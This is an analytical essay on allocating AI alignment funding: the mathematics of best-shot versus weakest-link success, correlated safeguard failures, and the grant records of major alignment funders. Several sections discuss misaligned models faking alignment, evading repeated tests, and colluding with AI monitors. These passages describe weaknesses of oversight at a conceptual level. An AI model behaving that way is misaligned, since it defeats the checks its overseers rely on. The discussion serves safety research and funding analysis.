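Raising one effort's chance of success from 30% to 60% adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of at least one success, and less than one point to the chance that all four succeed. In relative terms, however, it doubles the chance that all four succeed and raises the chance of at least one success by only about a seventh. Under the best-shot rule, the gain is the improvement multiplied by the chance that the other three all fail. Where every effort must succeed, the improvement is instead multiplied by the chance that the other three all succeed. When the other efforts are strong, improving a weak one therefore adds almost nothing under the best-shot rule but a lot when every effort must succeed.

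Adding a fifth effort makes success more likely if only one has to succeed, but less likely if all five do. Varian likewise found that systems become more reliable as people join when reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest effort.

Real problems can combine the rules. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, by the economist Charles Jones, models national income. In the model, a problem anywhere in a production chain cuts output sharply, while the economy as a whole depends disproportionately on its most productive activities. An alignment plan might similarly need four parts, while the field needs only one complete plan. Suppose a funder has eight teams, each with a 30% chance of success. If it uses them to build two separate plans, the chance that at least one is complete is 1.6%. If the parts are interchangeable, it could instead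 put two teams on each part, and the chance that every part has at least one success would be 0.51⁴, or 6.8%.

### What happens to the heavy tail

These rules also determine whether an outlier in one project remains an outlier in the combined result. Suppose each of n independent contributions follows a Pareto distribution with tail index α and a smallest value of 1. The best result and the sum both keep the tail index α, since one extreme contribution is enough to make either of them extreme. The worst of the n exceeds x only if all of them do:

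P(worst > x) = x^(−α) × x^(−α) × … × x^(−α) = x^(−nα)

The worst of n contributions therefore has a tail index of nα. For four contributions with an index of 1.5, that gives an index of 6, at which there are almost no outliers. One in a hundred single contributions is worth more than about 21.5 units, while one in a hundred sets of four has a worst member worth more than about 2.15. The top 1% of outcomes hold 22% of the total value for single contributions but 2% for the worst of four. If the other parts are worth 2 units each, a part worth 1,000 adds no more than a part worth 2.

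If independent Pareto contributions, which can be arbitrarily large, are multiplied, the product has the same tail index α as a single contribution but is even more unequal. With four contributions at α = 1.5, the chance of a product above 100 is 8.7%, compared with 0.1% for a single contribution. In Kremer's model, however, no quality can exceed 100%, so an exceptional part cannot make up for poor ones. Outcomes can still be skewed, although no team can produce more than the full value. If ten equally good workers make each product, and team quality is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the top tenth of teams produce 43% of the output.

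The bounded version seems to fit safety better, since a safeguard can at best stop everything it was built to stop. If every safeguard has to work, a funder would gain much less from finding outliers than evidence about citations, patents or start-ups suggests, because that evidence measures single results.

### One method that works

Nobody has measured which rule describes alignment, but researchers and developers have taken positions that imply one or another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a traditional view that the field is searching for *the* solution to the alignment problem. The paper calls this the "unitary model" because the view relies on finding a single, extremely dependable technique.

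Alignment is a best-shot problem if a successful method can be copied. A developer that found one could publish it, and the other attempts would no longer matter. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that without widespread international regulation, techniques should be "so good that everyone would want to use them", as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers adopted because it also made their models more useful. A dependable method that made models slower or weaker might never spread.

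Dung and Mai doubt that any single technique can provide the very high level of safety that catastrophic risks demand. They point out that users can still get around the restrictions on current models, and that every technique depends on people to write its code and physical devices to run it, all of which can fail. These are reasons to doubt that a perfect method will appear soon, but a much better method would still be useful because it would improve whatever else developers use.

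### Several imperfect safeguards

The large developers mostly describe a layered approach, called defence in depth, in which harm happens only if every safeguard fails at once. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal deployment of a model that works on long tasks after incidents with it, and had rebuilt its safety system around the same principle.

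*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is training the model to pursue the intended goals. Shah and colleagues expect that "there will remain some holes", so the second treats the model like a possibly disloyal employee, limiting its access, monitoring its actions and restricting the damage it could cause.

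Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes "many largely-independent lines of defense" for early systems at about the level of human experts. Developers would test a model with several methods, such as examining its internal computations and provoking it into bad behaviour. If any test found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. According to the essay, no single method would be reliable enough, but about half a dozen good ones together should be, without a deep breakthrough.

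How well this works depends partly on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose an aligned model always passes the tests, a misaligned one passes them all 1% of the time, and the developer keeps training models until one passes. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, the one that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If 99% of attempts do, the chance is about 50%. According to the essay, repeated testing and retraining can select for models that evade the tests, and the strategy is likely to fail for systems far beyond human ability.

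Layering follows the same mathematics as the best-shot rule, since one success is enough, but each safeguard can be much less reliable than a breakthrough, which has to work in nearly every situation. With layers, only one safeguard has to work in each situation, and it can be a different one each time. The layers together must still succeed in every situation. If four safeguards each stop 30% of dangerous actions, together they stop 76%, and the chance of stopping ten such actions in a row is about 6%, assuming that failures are independent.

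### Every developer must hold

Shah and colleagues also describe a weakest-link problem. They write that preventing misuse requires all frontier developers to put the necessary protections in place, because an attacker can switch to whichever system is least secure. If one incautious developer races ahead, they add, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much". Within a single company, by contrast, they treat safeguards as layers.

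*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, found that roughly 14–16% of the papers in each group it compared included the idea that racing makes safety a collective-action problem. Those papers largely agreed that competition undermines precautions and disagreed mainly about whether developers and states could make cooperation credible and enforceable. The review found only six papers that connected research communities on the related concern that individually safe AI systems may not be safe together.

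A good outcome may not require every part to hold. Shah and colleagues also want to use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly repairing software flaws in critical infrastructure. This could let one careful developer reduce the harm that a careless one causes. How much this helps depends on whether defenders can act as fast as attackers.

The three positions are partly about different stages. Discovering a method may need only one success, protecting a system may need one working safeguard in each dangerous situation, and protecting the world may need every leading developer to act. A funder who agrees with all three still has to judge which stage is weakest.

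### When safeguards fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If layers fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

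A little correlation between the layers' failures is enough to remove most of the benefit of having several layers. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time, but 1% of situations defeat every layer for the same reason, and the layers fail independently in all other situations.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
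| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

With the shared cause present, adding seven layers to the first three reduces the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Removing the shared cause would reduce it far more.

Software engineering provides evidence that such causes are common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also describes a newer study in which Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Combining five of the models' programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. The newer study is a preprint, and majority voting is stricter than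 a rule that requires only one working safeguard. Still, developers who use one AI model to check another face the same problem, especially if the two were trained similarly.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques. They considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- developers are unwilling to pay for it in money or lost performance;
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
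- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly;
- checking a task is not much easier than doing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's outputs | 5 |
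| AI feedback | An AI rates outputs using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
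| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The first three techniques take few resources and are widely compatible with current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A developer that used all three would have little protection against a model that learned early to fake good behaviour. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Dung and Mai identify only one condition that defeats both, the last on the list, and it threatens every technique except Scientist AI. However, they expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

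These entries are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They don't estimate how often any condition will occur. Their count for iterated amplification also looks too low, since they say that deception and collusion among the AIs might affect it. The analysis is more useful for showing that three similar techniques should not count as three layers than for ranking all seven techniques.

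Google DeepMind's two lines of defence may share a weakness too, because both rely on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge outputs too difficult for them to judge alone. Amplified oversight supplies the training signal, and it can also serve as the most capable level of monitoring after training. If it misses a kind of bad behaviour, training may fail to remove that behaviour and the monitors may fail to notice it. Shah and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They want safety arguments to account for possible collusion between AI monitors and the model they watch, and they suggest keeping the people who attack the safeguards separate from those who build them, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

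When every part must hold, correlation instead raises the chance of success. If four parts each have a 30% chance of success, all four succeed 0.8% of the time when they are independent, but 30% of the time when they succeed or fail together. Sharing one safety method across all developers could therefore make it more likely that they all succeed, but using one method for every layer of protection inside a company would weaken that protection.

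### What each structure implies for a budget

Suppose an effort's chance of success grows with the square root of its funding, and a quarter of the budget gives it a 30% chance. If one success is enough, four equal grants have a 76% chance of producing it, compared with 60% if one effort gets the whole budget. If the chance grew in proportion to funding instead, two efforts with half the budget each would have a 60% chance apiece and an 84% chance of at least one success, which is better than four grants. As with the best of n Pareto projects, spreading the budget is better only if returns diminish quickly enough. Follow-on money should go to the leading efforts, as in venture capital, and the funder loses nothing by dropping the rest once one has clearly succeeded.

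If all four parts are necessary, dropping any of them makes success impossible. With the same square-root returns, equal grants are best, and giving one part 40% of the budget and the others 20% each would cut the chance that all succeed from 0.81% to 0.73%. A funder might then spend part of a reserve on a project that is behind, or on a part that nobody has started, though a venture investor would usually avoid doing so.

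Equal grants are not always right either. Varian found that under a strict weakest-link rule everyone should make the same effort. If one of four parts costs three times as much as each of the others, it should therefore get half the budget. Under the multiplicative rule with square-root returns, it should still get a quarter, because raising any part's funding by a given percentage has the same effect on the result. Under both rules, a funder should also expect to pay for unglamorous work, since the part that limits the whole may have little chance of producing a famous paper.

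Dung and Mai advise funders of research on layered safeguards to favour techniques that fail differently from existing ones, often even over techniques that fail less. Suppose the existing safeguards miss 10% of dangerous actions. A new technique that misses 20% of all dangerous actions, but 80% of those the existing safeguards miss, would leave 8% unstopped. A technique that misses 50%, independently of the existing safeguards, would leave 5%. A grant-maker who compared only the two techniques' overall miss rates would fund the first, even though the second would stop more dangerous actions when combined with the existing safeguards.

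Funders could also pay for tests of safeguards in combination. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, both should miss about ten of every 1,000 attacks, so fifty joint misses would be clear evidence of a shared weakness. Anthropic proposes a harder test, in which researchers who know every safeguard try to build a misaligned model that gets past them all. If they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because many other misaligned models are possible.

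If safety depends on every developer avoiding disaster, a modest method that everyone adopts can help more than an excellent one that only one company uses. Suppose five developers each have an independent 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. The chance that all five do is 59%. Making one developer perfectly safe raises that combined chance to 66%, while raising each developer's chance to 95% brings it to 77%. Funding work to make a technique cheaper, easier to install or less harmful to a model's performance could therefore do more good than funding a better technique.

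## The record of alignment grants, and what carries over from venture capital

Alignment funders differ in how widely they spread their money. One now makes single grants of more than $100 million, while another's grants averaged about $43,000 over nine years. They publish the sums in some detail but say much less about what the money achieved.

### How the main funders divide their money

Open Philanthropy, the funder known for hits-based giving, now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

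Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. This second part works like a venture reserve, but its conditions concern whether Resolution can use the money, which is easier to judge than whether its research is succeeding.

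The Resolution grant is at most 16% of a year's budget of $1 billion or more. Coefficient Giving also recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be disloyal. It recommended another $68 million across three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If all three grants count towards 2026, they would be about 30% of the first $1 billion. Coefficient Giving also makes much smaller grants. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI alignment research (Barrett and Viteri)* records an award of $153,820 for work by a professor and a student, about a thousandth of Resolution's grant.

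The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations, which a few mostly part-time managers gave out as small grants. EA Funds, which ran it, reports more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. Coefficient Giving would need over 23,000 grants of the same average size to spend $1 billion. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its work, so very large grants may appeal partly because they take less effort per dollar.

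The LTFF closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head wrote that other funders now make many small alignment grants and that the managers had better uses for their time. Unusual grants, such as those to individuals or companies, had also taken a disproportionate amount of legal work. EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants are typically below $150,000. The new fund expects most grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest.

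The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his giving. For its 2025 round, twelve evaluators gave each application a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. Tallinn set similar curves for how far to defer to each evaluator. The evaluators therefore had to state how quickly returns diminish, which determines how concentrated a budget should be.

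The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 awards worth $34.3 million. The median award was about $240,000. The largest, $2.04 million for the AI Futures Project, was 6% of the total, and the nine largest, about a tenth of the awards, made up 35%. In the data examined earlier, the top tenth of patents and start-ups accounted for between 59% and 93% of the value, so SFF's spending is much less unequal than those outcomes. That is reasonable if its evaluators cannot tell in advance which awards will matter most.

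The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, charities and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose its first 60 grants from more than 800 applications. Staff reduced the applications to 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, then expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final selection. About 7.5% of all applicants won a grant, compared with 59% of those on the shortlist. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million per project. OpenAI, one of the donors, says it wants to support work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale", which is an argument for funding different approaches however heavy-tailed research impact is.

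| Funder | Period | Total | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (AI safety) | 2026, expected | Over $1 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 round | $34.3 million | 88 | $390,000 |
| Alignment Project | First round | Up to £27 million | 60 | At most £450,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017–2026 | Just under $35 million | Over 820 | About $43,000 |

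These totals are not strictly comparable, because SFF and the LTFF also paid for work outside alignment, and the Alignment Project's £27 million must cover later rounds too.

Some funders delegate the choice to others, which is called regranting. The foundation attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX asked 100 people to recommend grants, hoping they would know of promising projects its staff would miss. According to *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, the foundation thought this was working, but the programme ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. A new scheme, Lightcone Commons, brings together several donors and is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Donors choose which evaluators to follow, and those who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

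### Renewals and exits

Epoch's renewal is worth about $23 million a year, compared with less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years. Coefficient Giving says it encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger plans. It cites Redwood's record of opening up new research topics as a reason for funding it. These are judgements about past work, but Coefficient Giving has not published what evidence it would need to end a grant.

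Some renewals depend very little on new information. The LTFF again funded Ought, a non-profit trying to apply alignment ideas to practical tools, in its second round under its 2018 managers. Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) states that the reasoning was largely the same as for the first grant a few months earlier. The managers also wanted to reduce Ought's dependence on two other funders. That may be a good reason for a second grant, but a venture investor's reason would be that they had learned something since the first.

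SFF comes closer to a staged plan. Before the main decisions, it makes quick "Speculation Grants", and 82 of the 88 awards in 2025 followed one. These first grants totaled about $7.7 million, or $94,000 each on average. The later evaluation sometimes led to a very different amount. One research group, PIBBSS, received a $20,000 Speculation Grant and a final recommendation of just over $1 million. In seven cases the final recommendation was smaller than the Speculation Grant, which SFF had already paid. The difference, a cost of acting quickly, totaled $590,000. Because both decisions came within the same round, the second mostly reflected a closer look at the applicants and depended little on results from the first grant.

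Funders sometimes make an exit grant, a final payment that gives a project time to find other support. Coefficient Giving's update describes several renewals and new organisations but no exits, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the funder drops projects or compare those it dropped with those it kept.

### What became of the early grants

The most detailed public review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), covers the LTFF's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for evidence of each grantee's work and rated 23 grants. He left out five others because of a possible conflict of interest.

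| Rating | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or exceeded expectations, which is 48% by number and about 40% by money. If all six grants in the last row had also done well, the share by number would be 74%. Those six were the largest on average, so the review is least informative about the largest grants. When Sempere followed up on some of the silent grantees, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

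One of Sempere's two published examples is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. The nine videos Miles released over the next two years averaged 107,000 views, compared with about 20,000 before. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value probably depended on whether the videos led viewers to become researchers or donors, which he could not measure. The other example is a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow, which he rated as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's account. He kept the other ratings private because publicising failures might hurt grantees who had taken reasonable risks.

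Readers drew opposite conclusions from the success rate. Sempere at first found it disappointing, then considered that it might suit a fund aiming for hits. One commenter thought that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. The success rate alone cannot settle whether a fund is taking the right amount of risk. Suppose safe projects always succeed and are worth 2 units, while long shots have a 5% chance of being worth 100 units and are otherwise worth nothing. A portfolio that is half safe projects succeeds 52.5% of the time and is worth 3.5 units per grant on average. One that is a fifth safe projects succeeds only 24% of the time but is worth 4.4. If the long shots had a 1% chance of success, the first portfolio would be worth more, averaging 1.5 units per grant to the second's 1.2.

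The ratings also measure success against expectations, so a modest project and an ambitious one can receive the same rating. The commenter later pointed out that the results are consistent with one grant having produced 99% of the total impact, and that this grant could be among those that fell short of expectations. Sempere agreed that he should have considered the total value of each grant. The sample is also too small to contain many hits. If one grant in a hundred is exceptional, a sample of 23 has a 21% chance of including at least one.

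There are very few other evaluations. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a similar review. A departing chair of the LTFF wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had "fairly little insight into the fund's current operations". Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on the fund. It says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that this conclusion does not carry over to the LTFF's successor, which has new managers and a different remit. The LTFF's outgoing head attributes the fund's record mainly to particular people's judgement. The study of venture partners similarly found that individuals matter more than their firms.

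### A renewal costs the same after good news

Grantmakers' biggest advantage over venture capitalists is that a research team has no share price. In the earlier start-up example, good news raised the company's price in proportion to its chance of success, so a follow-on check earned no more per dollar than the first. Suppose a research team needs $250,000 a year, a breakthrough would be worth 100 units, and the first grant gives a 2% chance of one. That grant is worth 2 units. After good news, a renewal costs the same but gives an 8% chance, so it is worth 8 units, four times as much per dollar.

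That figure assumes the team would achieve nothing without the renewal. If the team would still have a 3% chance through another funder's support or its own persistence, the renewal adds only 5 units.

It also assumes that the good news is reliable. If good news came before 80% of eventual breakthroughs and also appeared in 19% of other projects, it would raise the chance of a breakthrough from 2% to about 8%. If those figures were 60% and 50%, the chance would rise only to 2.4%, and a renewal would be worth 1.2 times as much per dollar as the first grant. Because the price stays constant, a funder keeps the whole benefit of what it learns, but that benefit is small when the news is unreliable.

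Coefficient Giving's figures suggest that the price of research capacity stays roughly constant. Epoch's annual funding will rise by a factor of at least 2.7 while its capacity roughly triples. That factor is based on Epoch's average funding over the earlier period, which may understate what it was receiving by the end. Pay is rising, however. Coefficient Giving supports higher salaries so that grantees can compete for staff, and Resolution says its own pay is well above the norms for universities and charities. Higher salaries reduce what a budget buys, but they also make new projects more expensive, so renewing a promising project still has an advantage.

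### No price or sale corrects a mistake

*High-risk high-reward philanthropy* argues that philanthropists should copy venture capitalists. Both make subjective judgements about unpredictable projects and hold a portfolio of them, and most donors avoid risk, which may leave good long shots unfunded. The article's examples include Katharine McCormick, who funded early research on the contraceptive pill, and a foundation that gave early support to the protest group Extinction Rebellion UK in 2018. But these cases are famous because they succeeded, and the article acknowledges that it has no record of McCormick regarding her grants as long shots or diversifying them.

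A venture fund eventually finds out what most of its investments were worth, because new investors set a price, a buyer pays for the company, or the company closes. A research funder may not find out, since a weak group can continue for as long as someone pays its salaries and a strong one may never receive any clear sign that it succeeded.

Charities in other fields can sometimes measure results. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* describes how the research group Rethink Priorities compared seven vaccine research programmes with a charity that distributes malaria nets. Several programmes did better than the charity, by a factor of about 2 at realistic vaccination rates, and up to 30 for smallpox if the calculation included full eradication. Four did considerably worse, one by a factor of 40. Even with deaths as a common measure, the comparison depended heavily on its assumptions. Alignment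 funders have no such measure and no proven alternative to compare their grants with.

### Funders who share donors

A start-up that loses one investor's support can try others, and the studies of inside and outside rounds found that those investors' interest is a useful signal. Alignment researchers have fewer funders to try. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, which is Resolution's only funder so far, committed about ten times as much as SFF's main round.

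Counting funds also overstates how independent they are. Moskovitz and Tallinn are both donors to the first round of Lightcone Commons. According to EA Funds, Open Philanthropy once offered to match other donations to the LTFF at two to one, up to $3.5 million, to help the fund become less dependent on Open Philanthropy's money. Some people evaluate grants for several funds. A reader of the LTFF's closing announcement pointed out that, in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

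SFF's matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors give too, are a partial substitute for an outside investor. They made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of its 2025 recommendations. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, they made up $1.39 million of the $1.61 million it was offered. The pledges are a useful test only if the outside donors make their own judgement. If those donors give because SFF did, their donations add money but little information.

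The funders' wealth is also tied to the industry they are trying to make safer. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. She concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One passed on Claude's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure was higher. Another suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be less valuable if AI stalled, an assumption that funders rely on when they keep their reserves in AI shares.

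### Early signals are weak

The SFF round gives a rough idea of how much evaluators disagree. Its recommenders worked in three groups, called tracks. The main track recommended $46,000 for MIRI and $12,000 for PIBBSS, while the freedom track recommended $1.56 million and $1 million. For the AI Futures Project, the main track recommended more, $1.53 million against the freedom track's $361,000. Part of the difference comes from the tracks' different aims. Evaluators may also give less to a project that others have already covered, so the figures probably exaggerate the disagreement.

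Evaluators often have little time as well. Mowshowitz (2025), who sat on SFF's freedom track, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he spent far more than the required hours and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications. Coefficient Giving is also moving faster. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Speed is valuable if advanced AI may arrive soon, but a decision made in 12 days depends mostly on the applicant's reputation.

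People who have run these funds disagree about whether grant-makers should work full-time. The LTFF's outgoing head thinks full-time grant-makers struggle to develop deep views because they spend little time on technical work or on building organisations, so the LTFF relied on part-time grant-makers who did such work. EA Funds has given the LTFF's successor a full-time head, partly because it credits a full-time leader with the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund. Neither side has compared the results of grants made under the two arrangements.

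Resolution argues that theoretical alignment research offers more ways to check progress than experiments aimed at raising a score on some metric. A mathematician can verify a proof, but it may take years to learn whether the proof is useful for understanding a real AI system. The first year's signals are even weaker because, as described earlier, many novel papers start slowly.

### Grants that do harm

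Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they invested, even if the company causes great damage. A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* pointed out that philanthropists have no such protection, because a grant can leave the world worse off than if it had not been made. An alignment project might publish a dangerous method, intensify competition between AI companies, or weaken public support for regulation. A weak group can also do harm by filling a role that a more competent one would have taken.

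Counting possible harm lowers the expected value of both first grants and renewals. A project with a 2% chance of a result worth 100 units and a 1% chance of harm worth −100 has an expected value of 1 unit, half of what a funder who counted failures as zero would calculate. Early success often means that a project is gaining influence, which can raise both chances. If they rose to 8% and 4%, a renewal would be worth 4 units, but at 8% and 9% it would be worth −1, even though the project would look like the best in the portfolio.

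Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is hard to classify as a success or a failure. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million through their foundation in 2017. Judged by growth, OpenAI became one of the most successful grantees in the history of philanthropy. Whether the grant made AI safer is disputed. Critics argue that OpenAI sped up the race to build powerful systems, while some defenders reply that its researchers might otherwise have worked at larger companies that cared less about safety. The couple have no stake in OpenAI, but Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and that stake was worth an estimated $500 million by mid-November 2025. A funder concerned with risk cannot call either company a success from its valuation alone, as an investor could.

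### Exceptional people or many people

Alignment researchers also disagree about whom to fund. Some want to find a few exceptional people. One of them used to attribute the early alignment community's successes to luck. He now believes some people are reliably good, and has lost interest in recruiting large numbers in the hope that some do good work. He thinks the best thinkers on the subject are still mostly those who joined early.

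Another argument for selectivity is that a large sum could attract many people who do poor work. They would then set the field's standards, because ordinary researchers make up most of the audience and so decide which ideas spread. Newcomers and funders would no longer be able to find the good work. Cancer research can survive this because clinical trials eventually expose treatments that do not work, but alignment has no comparable test. For this reason, one prominent researcher would rather have no government funding for alignment than a very large amount.

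Opponents reply that picking the best people is expensive and unreliable. One critic argues that most grant-makers judge by superficial markers, so spreading money fairly evenly through training programmes may work almost as well. The same critic notes that many mathematicians in France hold permanent public posts, and that France has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, compared with 15 for the United States. Mathematics is a weak guide to alignment, because mathematicians can check one another's results far more easily than alignment researchers can. Machine learning is a closer comparison, since it is a large field that receives much public money and still makes progress, but its researchers can usually measure whether a new method works better.

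Joining the field early may also be a poor sign of talent. One researcher counted about a dozen people who studied at his college between 2017 and 2020 and now work full-time on AI safety. That was far more than from other colleges at the same university, which suggests that friends recruited one another. Early members may also think better because of years of practice and good company as well as talent.

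Both sides can be partly right, because researchers may differ greatly even if funders can't identify the best ones. The physicists discussed earlier differed in lasting ways, but three papers gave only a rough indication of who was better, and many applicants for a first alignment grant have written fewer than three.

### Small first grants, renewal and concentration

Funders use the venture comparison to justify several practices that need separate justifications. The case for making many small first grants is that nobody can identify the best projects at the start. If one in a hundred is exceptional, the LTFF's 820 grants should include about eight. A small funder doesn't need to reserve money for follow-on grants if larger funders will support the successes, just as different firms often lead a start-up's successive rounds. EA Funds expects to be this kind of early funder and says that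 many organisations received their first money from the LTFF, but it doesn't say how many later won larger grants from others. That figure would be the closest equivalent of Carta's count of seed-funded companies that reach a Series A, although a second funder's support wouldn't prove that the work was useful.

Renewing grants based on evidence of progress has the strongest case for working better in philanthropy than in venture capital, because the funder doesn't pay a higher price when a project does well. It also requires the strongest evidence. Ought's second grant and most of SFF's follow-up awards came too soon for research results to have influenced them much, so they are weak evidence of whether alignment funders can recognise a project that is going unusually well.

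A funder can concentrate its money on a few grantees without staging its grants. Coefficient Giving wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction, and Resolution received its $160 million as a new organisation. The venture capital evidence gives little support for a large first bet, since the AngelList managers' larger first checks did hardly better than their typical ones. Resolution argues that it needs enough researchers in several related areas to work closely together, and enough computing to keep pace with AI companies. This is an argument about fixed costs, like the one for a minimum grant size, and it can justify a very large grant even if outcomes are not heavy-tailed. But it applies only to work that needs such scale, and if several parts of alignment must all succeed, a funder also has to check that its largest grants have not left one of them without a team.
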